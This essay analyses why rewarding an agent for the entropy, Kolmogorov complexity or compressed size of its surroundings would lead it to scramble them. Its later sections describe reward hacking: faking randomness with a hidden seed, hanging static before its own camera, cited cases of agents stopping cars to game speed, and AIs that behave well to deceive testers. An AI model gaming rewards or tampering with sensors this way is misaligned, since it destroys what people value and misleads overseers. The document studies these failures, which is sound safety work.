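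Counting digits doesn't reveal the pattern. A number is normal in base 10 if every block of digits, of any length, occurs as often in the long run as it would in noise. Mathematicians believe that π is normal but have not proved it. They have proved that Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, is normal, even though it just lists the whole numbers in order.

A program that gives a digit sequence's position in π instead of quoting the sequence doesn't shorten the description on average. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that every 13-digit sequence occurs somewhere in the first 294.4 trillion digits of π, as the mathematician Michael Kleber recorded in April 2026. But a position near the end of that range takes 15 digits to write, two more than the sequence itself. There are ten trillion 13-digit sequences, and any scheme for telling them apart needs 13 digits on average.

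The pseudorandom grid is the same kind of case. If its generator takes 1,000 bits, the generator and the 128-bit seed together limit the grid's score to about 1,130, well below the limit for the town. One generator with 128-bit seeds can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible grids. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) uses "apparent" randomness for high-entropy data that a short program can generate, and "true" randomness for data with high Kolmogorov complexity. Its example of apparent randomness is a chaotic process, which follows a fixed rule but looks erratic.

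| State | Kolmogorov complexity in bits |
|---|---|
| Blank, checkerboard or wallpaper | a few dozen |
| Pseudorandom pattern | at most about 1,130, with a 1,000-bit generator |
| Town plan | at most about 3,000 plus overhead |
| The town's black cells, scattered at random | almost always about 8,800 |
| Coin flips | at least 9,990 in over 99.9% of cases |

Kolmogorov complexity therefore puts the two kinds of gray static on opposite sides of the town, although they look the same.

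### How far a deterministic world can raise its complexity

An agent in a world without chance can't raise Kolmogorov complexity very far, however thoroughly it stirs things up. Let $s_0$ be the initial state, $f$ the rules of the world and $a$ the agent's program, and suppose that nothing outside interferes. A program that contains all three, together with the number $t$, can run the world forward for $t$ steps and print the result. Hence

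$$K(s_t) \le K(s_0) + K(f) + K(a) + \log_2 t + 2\log_2 \log_2 t + c.$$

The terms with $t$ are the bits needed to write down the number of steps in a form that marks its own end. Aaronson uses this argument in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* to explain why Kolmogorov complexity is an awkward stand-in for physical entropy. A simulated gas or a set of billiard balls visibly gets more disordered, but its Kolmogorov complexity can grow only logarithmically with time.

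That logarithm is small in practice. A billion steps add about 40 bits. Ebtekar and Hutter count in units of Planck time, far shorter than anything a clock can measure, and find that any duration up to the present age of the universe takes fewer than 219 bits to write.

Suppose the town takes 3,000 bits to describe, and the rules and the agent's program together take 1,500. After a billion steps, the grid scores at most about 4,540 bits plus a constant, though it may have looked like gray static long before then. The agent would have destroyed the town to raise the score by at most about half.

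Each coin flip raises this limit by at most one bit, because its outcome can be treated as one more input that the program has to contain. The agent in the example needs about 5,500 flips to bring the grid's complexity to 10,000 bits. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a sharper result for reversible rules, where each state has exactly one predecessor. If the state and the rules share no information, applying the rules once can't lower the complexity by more than a constant or raise it by more than the complexity of the rules. They conclude that a substantial rise requires randomness.

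The bound includes the length of the agent's own program, and a large neural network may hold billions of incompressible bits. Such an agent could fill a small grid with digits from its weights and score close to the maximum without flipping any coins. This works only until it has used up the weights, which would fill little of an environment the size of a city.

The other qualification is that physical environments supply plenty of randomness. Ebtekar and Hutter explain that in classical physics it comes from coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed state with averages over small regions. Details too fine to appear in the averages still affect what happens next, so the result is random to anyone who sees only the averages. When an agent shakes a box of dice, tiny differences in its grip decide how they land. A robot can therefore get as many random bits as it needs. The limit matters most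 in simulations and computer games, where a pseudorandom generator usually produces the apparent chance events.

Deterministic stirring can raise the reward again if the measure allows only programs that finish quickly. The program that reruns the world may take as long as the world did, and a time limit would then exclude it. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) makes this point about slow dynamics, where the ordinary complexity barely changes but the time-limited version may rise. A fast pseudorandom generator would still meet the time limit, so its output would keep a low score as long as the program may include the seed. To an observer without the seed, the same output may look random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a time-bounded entropy that measures how random data are to an observer with limited computing power, which is closer to what a human or a practical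 reward program could measure.

### Why no program can compute the reward

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The proof is a version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer that no phrase of fewer than twenty words describes". That phrase has thirteen words, so if the integer exists, the phrase describes it, which contradicts the definition. In ordinary language, the paradox only shows that "describes" is too vague. The proof avoids this vagueness by using programs instead of phrases.

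No program can compute $K$ for every string. Suppose one could, and that it is a million bits long. Then adding a short loop gives a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least two million. Such a string exists, since there are too few shorter programs to print every string. The whole program, including the number two million, is slightly more than a million bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a program of any length, because writing down a large number $m$ takes only about $2\log_2 m$ bits.

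For grids of one fixed size, a finite table of the right answers exists. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a surprisingly compact substitute for it, Chaitin's number Ω, which is the probability that a universal computer eventually stops if coin flips supply its program. The first 10,000 bits of Ω would be enough to determine which programs of up to 10,000 bits ever stop. Running the ones that stop would reveal the shortest program for almost any grid that has a program of that length or shorter. This is useless in practice because the computation would take unimaginably long and there is no general way to obtain the bits. Landsman quotes Chaitin's theorem that any consistent and sufficiently comprehensive mathematical theory can determine only finitely many of them.

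A designer can still approach $K$ from above. A computer runs all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and records the length of every program that prints the grid. The shortest length so far is an upper bound on $K$, and it eventually reaches the true value. But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that prints the grid may still be running. A designer who based a reward on this bound would also have to lower past rewards each time someone found a shorter program.

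No program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity from below. Suppose a program outputs a number for every string, and that number never exceeds the string's complexity. If the outputs had no upper limit, searching for the first string with a large enough output would produce the same contradiction as before. So the outputs can never be much larger than the length of the program itself.

Mathematical proof has the same limit. *Computability of entropy and information in classical Hamiltonian systems* (Kim, 2008) states Chaitin's result that a system with $n$ bits of axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than $n + c$, where $c$ is a constant. Suppose the axioms, together with a program that lists every proof, take 5,000 bits. A slightly longer program could search the list for a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 6,000, and print that string.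 If the system proves only true statements, the search must fail, because otherwise a program of little more than 5,000 bits would print a string that needs more than 6,000. The counting argument proves that over 99.9% of grids have a complexity above 9,990, but these axioms can't prove that of any particular grid.

The person giving the reward can verify that a grid is simple by running a short program that prints it, but they can't verify from the grid alone that it is complex. If they watched the agent make the grid by flipping fair coins, they can be almost certain it is complex, but only because they know how it was made. An agent that claims to have flipped coins could secretly use a seed instead and produce a grid that passes every practical test.

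Limiting the computing time makes the measure computable but doesn't lower the score of noise. Hutter describes Leonid Levin's version, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and takes the smallest total. The added term can only raise a score, so over 99.9% of coin-flip grids still get at least 9,990. The same is true of any reward that never falls below the true complexity. If the reward's calculation also fails to find the hidden seed behind pseudorandom static, that static scores as high as noise, and the agent can earn the same reward without flipping coins.

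## Compressed file size as a practical reward

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but any laptop can compress a file. A designer can therefore save the state of the world as a file, run a lossless compressor on it and pay the agent for the size of the result. With the decompressor's length added, the compressed size also limits Kolmogorov complexity from above:

$$K(x) \le L(x) + d + c,$$

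where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits, $d$ is the length of the decompressor and $c$ is a small constant. As *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) points out, the added terms depend on the compressor but not on the string. For noise the bound is close, since a real compressor turns $n$ fair coin flips into about $n$ bits, as *The similarity metric* notes. For data with structure the bound can be far too high, because a compressor finds only some kinds of structure.

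As with the town plan, the decompressor can be larger than the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes a compressor built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which gives short codes to whatever the model predicts well. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. But the decompressor needs the model, and including it brings the total to about 140 times the original size. A conventional compressor takes up a few kilobytes at most.

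### How gzip shortens a file

The common compressor gzip uses a method called DEFLATE, and Deutsch (1996) sets out its format in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*. DEFLATE first replaces repeated runs of bytes with pointers, a technique from Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. The compressor reads the data one byte (8 bits) at a time and looks for runs that already occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes. If it finds a match of at least three bytes, it can write a pointer that gives the distance back and the number of bytes to copy, up to 258. Otherwise it writes the byte itself.

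*An Explanation of the Deflate Algorithm* (Feldspar, 1997) demonstrates this on the 25 characters "Blah blah blah blah blah!". The compressor first writes out "Blah b", which contains no repeats because "B" and "b" are different characters. After that, every character except the exclamation mark matches the one five places earlier, so a single pointer can tell the decompressor to go back 5 characters and copy 18. The decompressor can copy more than 5 characters because it can reuse the ones it has just written. The 25 characters become seven single characters and one pointer.

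DEFLATE then applies Huffman coding, which gives shorter codewords to more frequent items. The procedure joins the two rarest items into a group, treats the group as one item with their combined frequency, and repeats until everything is in one group. Each join adds a 0 to the front of every codeword in one of the two joined items and a 1 to the front of every codeword in the other. For the four weather reports with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this produces the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. If all items are equally frequent, the codewords are about equally long and save no space.

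A code table tailored to a file has to be stored in it, so for very short texts DEFLATE's built-in table gives a smaller result. The built-in table uses 8 bits for each ordinary character. With it, the "Blah" string shrinks from 25 bytes to 10, or 80 bits: 56 for its seven characters, 14 for the pointer and 10 to mark the start and end.

Shannon's random letters, "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", contain no run of three characters that occurs twice, so the compressor can't use a pointer. The 17 characters take up 136 bits and the markers 10, so the output is 19 bytes, two more than the original. A long file of such letters would shrink to about 60% of its size, because it uses only 27 of the 256 possible bytes and a tailored table can give those bytes shorter codewords. If all 256 bytes are equally likely and independent, neither pointers nor codewords help.

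### Why no compressor shrinks every file

The counting argument about short programs also applies to compressed files. There are fewer files shorter than $n$ bits than files of $n$ bits, so by the pigeonhole principle, a compressor that shrank every $n$-bit file would turn at least two of them into the same compressed file, and the decompressor could not recover both.

A compressor that shrinks even one file must lengthen another. Suppose it shrank some $n$-bit file to $m$ bits and never lengthened any file. Every file of up to $m$ bits would then compress to a file of up to $m$ bits. No two files can share a compressed version, so these would use up all the files of up to $m$ bits and leave none for the $n$-bit file.

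When compression doesn't help, DEFLATE can store the data unchanged, which adds only 5 bytes for each block of 32 kilobytes, or about 0.015%. The gzip format adds a header and a checksum. *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity* (Olifer, 2017) measured the effect on files of 1,024 bytes. Random bytes grew to 1,053 bytes, while zeros shrank to 35. When four bits of every byte were random and the other four fixed, the compressed files averaged 520 bytes, close to the 512 bytes of randomness they contained.

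DEFLATE can't compress even a blank file to less than about a thousandth of its original size, because each pointer copies at most 258 bytes and takes at least 2 bits. The technical notes of zlib, a widely used DEFLATE library, report that 50 megabytes of zeros compressed to about 49 kilobytes. A blank world's gzip score therefore grows in proportion to its size, while its Kolmogorov complexity grows only with the logarithm of its size.

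### Two meanings of "compression ratio"

Researchers define the compression ratio in two opposite ways. *Language Modeling Is Compression* divides compressed size by original size, the definition used here, so noise scores about 1 and lower numbers mean better compression. *Highly-sensitive measure of complexity captures boolean networks regimes and temporal order* (2024) uses the same fraction and calls it an intuitive measure of randomness. Others divide original size by compressed size. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports about 6x for one set of bird recordings and treats 1x as no compression. Deutsch writes that English text usually compresses "by a factor of 2.5 to 3", or 0.33 to 0.4 under the first definition.

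An agent rewarded for a high ratio of compressed to original size would get the most reward from noise. Confusing this ratio with its inverse would reverse the incentive, so that a blank world would give the most reward.

### The five grids and the tie between two kinds of static

The 10,000-cell grid fits in a 1,250-byte file, with eight cells packed into each byte. The gzip sizes below follow from the format's rules, except for the town plan's assumed 3,000 bits.

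| State | Kolmogorov complexity in bits | gzip size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | a few dozen | about 230 |
| Checkerboard | a few dozen | about 300 |
| Town plan | at most about 3,000 plus overhead | 3,000 (assumed) |
| Pseudorandom pattern | at most about 1,130 | about 10,180 |
| Coin flips | at least 9,990 in over 99.9% of cases | about 10,180 |

The pseudorandom pattern's Kolmogorov complexity is below the limit for the town, but its compressed size ties with that of the coin flips. An agent rewarded for gzip file size can therefore replace true randomness with a pseudorandom generator that takes little compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that the programming library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. An agent could color the cells the same way. The limit on Kolmogorov complexity in a deterministic world does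 not apply to compressed size, so an agent in a computer game without chance events could still collect the full reward for static.

A better compressor would not break the tie, provided that it runs in a reasonable time and the generator is good. Any compressor can shrink fewer than one coin-flip grid in 500,000 by 20 bits or more. If it often shrank the generator's output by that much, it would be a quick test for telling that output from coin flips, and a good generator passes every quick test. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* similarly proves that, for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length, the entropy of the generator's $n$ output bits falls short of $n$ by at most about 2 bits plus a negligible term. The theorem applies to generators that meet the cryptographic definition. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but have not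 proved it.

### Structure that compressors miss

A rule much simpler than a cryptographic one can produce a file that gzip can't compress. If all byte values are equally common in every part of the file, and no three-byte run recurs within 32,768 bytes, then DEFLATE, gzip's compression method, saves nothing and the file gets the same score as noise.

The digits of π are a standard example. *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) notes that a close relative of gzip's method compresses them little, if at all, and recommends trying several compressors and keeping the smallest result. When *Estimating the Algorithmic Complexity of Stock Markets* (2015) tested artificial stock returns built from π, the compression tools could not compress them.

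Compressors such as gzip also fail to detect counting. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a 74-byte (592-bit) example made mostly of runs such as 110, 113, 116. A program that generates the runs takes 320 bits in their encoding, while gzip needs more than 592. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) argues that such compressors really estimate Shannon entropy, since their designers built them to find repetition and not other regularities.

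DEFLATE also fails to compress some visible patterns. It copies earlier data only in its original order, so a grid of static whose right half mirrors its left would score close to 10,000 bits, although its Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 5,000. It also cannot copy from more than 32,768 bytes back, so if an agent covered a large environment with copies of one 40,000-byte block of static, the gzipped file would be about as large as one for pure noise.

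What a compressor misses depends on what its designers had in mind. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the audio compressor FLAC left Wikipedia at 89.5% of its size, not far from noise, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. More capable compressors don't help the reward, however, because they lower the scores of structured data and leave noise where it was:

| Data, 1 gigabyte each | gzip | Chinchilla, not counting the model |
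|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3% | 8.3% |
| Speech | 36.4% | 21.0% |
| Patches of photographs | 70.7% | 48.0% |
| Random data | 100.0% | 100.8% |

Under some compressors, other data gets a higher reward than noise. A small network of 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, expanded random data to 224.0% of its size but speech to 228.2%. Such a compressor uses long codes for data to which the network assigns low probability, so confident wrong predictions produce larger files than spreading probability evenly. An agent rewarded for file size under that network would look for data the network predicts especially badly, which need not be noise.

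### An image generator paid for file size

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used file size as a reward for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. The model generated pictures of 398 kinds of animal, all with the same dimensions, and the reward for each picture was its size as a JPEG file. JPEG discards some detail, unlike lossless compression, but it also needs more bytes for fine, irregular detail.

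When the reward was for large files, the generator learned to add high-frequency noise (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) and sharp edges rather than richer scenery or more animals, which could also have earned reward. JPEG encodes both noise and sharp edges poorly. When the reward was for small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. The experiment did not examine what happens when training goes too far, so it doesn't establish that the pictures would eventually turn into pure static.

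*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) obtained a similar result by rewarding the difference between an image and its JPEG version, which produced busy, high-frequency foregrounds and backgrounds. The file-size reward is still used to test training methods, including in *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026), which notes that the reward encourages high-frequency detail.

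### Ranking cellular automata by compressed size

Cellular automata allow a cleaner comparison because equally short rules can produce static, stripes or, in a few cases, intricate structures. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. These three cells have eight possible color combinations, and a rule assigns a new color to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Stacking the successive rows gives a picture. Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes of behavior: uniform, periodic, chaotic, and complex with localized structures.

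*Compression-Based Investigation of the Dynamical Properties of Cellular Automata and Other Systems* (Zenil, 2009) ran all 256 rules for 200 steps from a single black cell, compressed the resulting pictures with DEFLATE and ranked them by compressed size. For simple rules, the compressed size stayed flat or grew slowly. For chaotic rules such as rule 30, it approached the uncompressed size. Automatic grouping by compressed size separated 243 rules that look trivial or nested from 13 that look random or complex. Those 13 include only four distinct rules if rules that differ only by swapping left with right or black with white are counted as the same.

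This grouping separates dull rules from the rest, but it puts the chaotic rule 30 together with rule 110, the standard example of localized structures. A second round of grouping divided them further. For a reward, though, the order of the rules by compressed size matters more than the groups, and an agent choosing by that order would favor the chaotic ones.

Zenil treats compressed size as a good approximation to the length of the shortest program. This approximation fails for rule 30, because a short program can draw any of the 256 pictures from the 8 bits of the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps. The ranking reflects how much repetition DEFLATE can find.

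### Searching for automata with structure

In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) looked for automata in which lifelike structures form and persist. They first tried compressed size as the score, running each of the 256 elementary rules for 512 steps and compressing the final row. The six highest scores all belonged to chaotic rules, and the rules with localized structures scored in the middle. Rewarding intermediate sizes doesn't solve the problem, because disorder that is still spreading also compresses to an intermediate size.

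They next compressed two moments of the same run together. If structures survive from one moment to the other, their second copy takes few extra bytes, so the joint file is smaller than the two separate files combined. On its own, this score favored rules that leave the row unchanged or only shift it sideways, so the team also had to require that the compressed size grow during the run.

The method didn't work on two-dimensional grids. DEFLATE needs a single line of symbols, so the rows of a 256-by-256 grid would have to be laid end to end. Vertical neighbors would then be 256 symbols apart, splitting a small shape into separate pieces. A rotated or flipped shape would no longer match its earlier form. When one whole grid follows another, each cell's earlier state is 65,536 symbols back, twice as far as DEFLATE can reach, so it can't match even a stationary shape to its copy in the previous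 grid.

Cisneros and colleagues replaced the compressor with a small neural network that predicts each cell from its neighbors. They train it on the grid at time $T$ and record its average prediction error, $L^{(T)}$. They then apply the same network, without further training, to the grid $\tau$ steps later. The score is

$$\mu_\tau = \frac{L^{(T)}}{L^{(T+\tau)}}.$$

A low score means what the network learned soon stopped being useful, as happens when disorder spreads over a calm background. A high score means the grid was not trivial to predict, but its regularities lasted.

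For a test, they generated 500 two-dimensional rules with three cell colors and labeled 46 of them interesting by eye. They had to bias this sampling, because drawing every entry of a rule at random gave completely disordered behavior more than 99% of the time. They then used each measure to sort rules into interesting and uninteresting:

| Method | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Call every rule uninteresting | 90% |
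| Compressed size between two thresholds | 91.3% |
| Table of neighborhood frequencies | 92.6% |
| Neural network score | 95.3% |

Ranking rules by compressed size was barely better than ranking them without looking at the data. With the best settings for ranking, the network's ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and its top 100 included 41 of the 46 interesting rules. In wider searches, the network found gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and cell-like shapes that copy themselves. Conway's Game of Life, an automaton known for its gliders, scored in the top 1%, not counting runs that froze.

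The labels record only the team's impression of what looks interesting, and the experiment didn't optimize for the score. An agent trying to raise the score could fill the grid with new random noise at both times. The network would then predict about equally badly each time, so the score would be close to 1, as it would for a town where nothing changed.

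## Why an agent paid for these measures would randomize its environment

A formula that ranks noise first does no harm until an agent acts on it. An agent with a complexity reward would scramble its surroundings if all of these premises hold:

1. The reward depends on the measured state of the surroundings, and the agent chooses its actions for the reward they bring.
2. Noise has the highest score, or nearly the highest.
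3. The agent is able to produce noise and to foresee that noise would score well.
4. Noise costs the agent less than structure with the same score.
5. Nothing else in the reward outweighs the gain.

The proofs about Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity show only how high noise scores on these measures. The conclusion that an agent would randomize its environment also depends on premises about the agent and its world, any of which could be false.

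Suppose that 2,000 of the cells in the 10,000-cell world with the town are an empty field. If the agent leaves everything alone, the score stays at 3,000 bits. If it builds a district on the field, at the town's average of 0.3 bits per cell, the score rises to 3,600. If it sets every cell by a coin flip, the score rises to about 10,000. An agent with only the first two options would build, as the advocates of complexity rewards hope, but an agent with all three would scramble the town because that scores highest.

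*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward hackable if it ever ranks a worse course of action above a better one. This is a weak condition because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a reward is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the behavior it produces will be good or bad. The complexity reward has a more specific fault, which is that it ranks a state nobody wants above all others.

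### What the sensor records

The reward depends on the robot's data, which can change while the world stays the same. A robot can get the full score without touching the town by hanging a screen of static in front of its own camera. If that is the easiest option, the town survives, although nothing in the reward protects it. A designer who prevents this, for example by adding cameras that the robot can't reach, makes scrambling the real town more attractive.

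Sensors can also miss fine detail. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette note that eyes, telescopes and microscopes pick out large features more easily than small ones. Suppose the camera can't see single cells, so it divides the grid into 100 blocks of 10 by 10 cells and records each block as light (fewer than 25 black cells), gray (25 to 75) or dark (more than 75). A block of coin flips has about 50 black cells, plus or minus 5, so the camera almost always records it as gray. The whole grid looks gray, and its score is close to zero.

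A blurry sensor removes the incentive for fine static, but the agent can make coarser noise. It picks light, gray or dark at random for each of the 100 blocks and fills the block to match. The camera then records $100 \log_2 3$, or about 158 bits, and no other method has a higher expected score. The blur protects the town only if the agent can't rearrange anything large enough for the sensor to detect.

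### Weak agents and limited reach

Most known failures of badly specified rewards require a capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A complexity reward takes only a few lines to state, so it supplies very little of this information. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which can be expected to fall over and lie there.

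Random behavior can be safe even when the reward is for randomness, because random actions don't always produce a random world. A robot that sends random signals to its joints leaves the city around it as it was. To scramble the city, it would need to operate heavy machinery, find fuel and get past the people trying to stop it. But if an agent sets the color of every cell directly, its first random output, before any training, already earns close to the maximum reward. Weakness therefore protects the surroundings only when randomizing the state that the reward measures takes a lot of skilled work.

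Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent a catastrophe and lead the agent to achieve something valuable. For example, if an agent can only build houses, the best it can do is add the district.

Other limits on the agent reduce the damage, but randomizing still raises its reward. An agent that can reach only one yard of 400 white cells gains up to about 370 bits by filling the yard with random black and white cells. An agent that can move black cells but not add any can still reach about 8,800 bits.

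In a closed world without chance, the limit for the town was about 4,540 bits after a billion steps. That is still more than the 3,600 bits the agent would get for building the district. The limit also doesn't apply to a reward based on gzip.

### Why disordered states are easy to reach

An agent needs a plan to build a town but not to produce static. At most about one grid in $2^{7{,}000}$ is as simple as the town, so an agent that keeps recoloring cells without a plan will almost certainly end up with a more complex grid.

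The same reasoning underlies the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. Aaronson recounts Carroll's view that the law is almost a tautology, because systems tend to move toward generic configurations, and if they didn't, those configurations wouldn't be generic. The puzzle is why the universe began with so much order.

Even slight damage can raise the score more than construction does. Suppose the agent picks 100 of the 10,000 cells at random and reverses their colors. A program can print the result by printing the original town and then applying a list of changes. There are $\binom{10{,}000}{100}$ ways to choose the cells, so the list takes about 803 bits. Reversing 1% of the cells can therefore add up to about 800 bits, compared with 600 for a whole new district. It adds the full amount only where the changed cells interrupt a regular pattern,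 such as a straight wall or an empty yard.

In physical systems the numbers are far larger. *Entropy and perpetual computers* counts the configurations of a gas by dividing its volume $V$ into small cells of volume $\Delta V$. Each of the $N$ particles can be in any of $V/\Delta V$ cells, so there are $(V/\Delta V)^N$ configurations, and specifying one of them takes

$$N \log_2 \frac{V}{\Delta V} \text{ bits}.$$

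Doubling the volume of a gas adds exactly one bit of entropy per particle. A liter of air at room temperature holds about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so an agent could add that many bits just by opening a valve and letting the air spread into an empty container of the same size.

### Heat

Heating something adds even more. The University of Calgary's *Water Properties* lists the specific heat of liquid water as 4.184 joules per gram per degree. Warming a kilogram of water from 300 to 301 kelvins therefore raises its entropy by

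$$1{,}000 \times 4.184 \times \ln\frac{301}{300} \approx 13.9 \text{ joules per kelvin}.$$

One bit corresponds to $k \ln 2$, or about $9.57 \times 10^{-24}$ joules per kelvin, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the entropy increase by this value gives about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ bits. A two-kilowatt kettle supplies the heat in about two seconds.

A library of 100 million books, each a million characters long and stored uncompressed at 8 bits per character, would hold $8 \times 10^{14}$ bits. Warming the water by one degree adds as many bits as nearly two billion such libraries would hold. If a reward counted all of these bits equally, any change to the world's books, cities or species would be negligible next to a small change in temperature.

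The conversion between bits and heat holds quantitatively. Fisher and Hong (2025), in *Thermodynamic Entropy as Information*, simulated the atoms of metals, semiconductors, oxides and other materials, as solids and liquids near their melting points. They compressed the atoms' positions with a purpose-built algorithm and multiplied the number of bits by $k \ln 2$. The results agreed with standard entropy calculations to within 2 joules per kelvin per mole, or less than 2%. They had to choose how precisely to record the positions, because the file grows without limit as the detail gets finer. They got the right absolute values by stopping near the scale at which quantum mechanics blurs an atom's position.

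A reward for compressed size would thus reward heating and melting things if its data included the position of every atom. Dmytry was describing such a reward when he agreed in *complexity based moral values* that the way to maximize a person's complexity is to heat them. Cameras don't record the positions of atoms, and a photograph of the water looks the same before and after the kettle is switched on. An agent whose reward comes from photographs would have no reason to warm the water, and would instead scramble objects large enough to see.

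### The cost of noise and the cost of structure

Only noise can score near the top of the scale. A grid that scores close to 10,000 bits has almost no regularity, so it can't be a town. The effort needed to make noise or structure affects the agent's choice when its time or energy is limited, or when the reward stops rising before the maximum.

Suppose a designer caps the reward at 3,600 bits. The new district and the scrambled town now earn the same reward, and an agent indifferent between them would choose whichever takes less work. The district adds 600 bits, but it takes up 2,000 cells and every wall has to be in the right place. Static adds one bit per cell on bare ground, so 600 cells of it anywhere on the field earn the same amount. The cap saves the existing town in this example because the agent can fill part of an empty field and stop. Without a field, it would have to scramble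 part of the town, which gains about 0.7 bits per cell, so about 860 cells would be enough.

Structure can sometimes be easier to create than disorder. An agent that controls a factory for prefabricated houses may find it easier to build a street than to demolish one, especially if people defend the old street and welcome the new one. Some kinds of disorder also don't last. The warmed water cools again, so an agent rewarded for the level of entropy at each step has to keep heating it or insulate it. The agent also needs working hardware and a power supply to keep collecting reward, so it has a reason to leave those intact. These exceptions depend on the practical drawbacks of creating disorder, not on the complexity measure, and those drawbacks can change as the agent acquires better tools.

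### Penalties and competing rewards

The loss rule, which penalizes lost complexity, doesn't protect the town from scrambling. Scrambling raises the complexity score by about 7,000 bits, so the penalty is zero. The rule would penalize the agent for replacing the town with a parking lot, but not for turning it into static. Used alone, the rule gives the agent no reason to make static, but adding it to a reward for complexity doesn't change the incentive to scramble.

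In practice an agent would also have a job. Let $T$ be the reward for completing a task that needs the town, and let $\lambda$ be the extra reward for each bit of complexity. Scrambling everything gains 7,000 bits and forfeits the task, so it pays once

$$7{,}000\,\lambda > T.$$

With $T = 1{,}400$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.2$. If a designer set $\lambda$ below this, an agent forced to choose between the whole town and the whole grid of static would keep the town.

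The agent can also scramble only part of the town. Suppose the task needs only the northern half, and each half contains 1,500 bits. Scrambling the southern half raises that half's score to 5,000 without reducing the task reward, so the agent gains from it for any $\lambda$ above zero, provided the scrambling itself carries no penalty. The task reward protects the northern half better than before, because scrambling it too would add only 3,500 bits, which outweighs the lost task reward only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4.

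The timing of the rewards weakens the protection further. If the agent receives $T$ when it finishes the job, it can finish first and scramble the northern half afterward. If it receives the complexity reward at every step, the gain from scrambling accumulates, while $T$ arrives only once. Over 100 steps, the agent gets more total reward by scrambling everything at $\lambda = 0.002$.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a more general version of this problem in a statement included in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. He writes that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and resources are limited, so the AI can always get more of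 one attribute by giving up some of another. The AI's objective rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. If the AI's changes to the world eventually settle down, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could reduce it further to improve its score.

An AI might already damage the southern half of the town if it had a use for the land or the materials, but a complexity reward lets it gain from the damage itself, even if it has no use for anything there. The theorem does, however, depend on a trade-off between livability and complexity. Early in a town's growth, when the ground is mostly bare, making the place more livable can also make it more complex.

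### Why testing might not reveal the fault

That early agreement can hide the problem. If an agent starts with bare ground and can only put up walls and roofs, each new street raises its score, and the designers see a town taking shape. Even after it gains other skills, it may keep building for a while if it still lacks the equipment for large-scale scrambling. Its behavior can change even if its objective doesn't, because it always picks the highest-scoring option it has.

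The reference page *context disaster* calls this pattern "more options, more problems". Let $V$ measure how good an outcome is for people, let $V_0$ be the value of never running the AI, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the plans with the highest reward among the few options available during testing and the many available later. The pattern occurs when

$$V(\pi_1) > V_0 > V(\pi_2).$$

In the example, $\pi_1$ is the new district, $V_0$ is the value of the town without an AI, and $\pi_2$ is the coin flips. The page responds to the objection, summarized by the philosopher John Danaher, that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before its release. But good results in one situation guarantee good results in another only if the two are alike in the relevant ways, and an AI with more options is in a different situation. The page also discusses AIs that behave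 well to deceive their testers, though a complexity reward can go wrong without any deception.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observed sudden changes of this kind in simulations. In one, an AI controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted shorter commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the person in the stopped car never got to work. The team tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. In five cases, more capable agents did worse by the designers' real standard, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. These failures occurred even though the flawed reward and the real standard were strongly correlated in most cases. The correlation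 between complexity and value among existing cities and forests may not prevent similar failures either.

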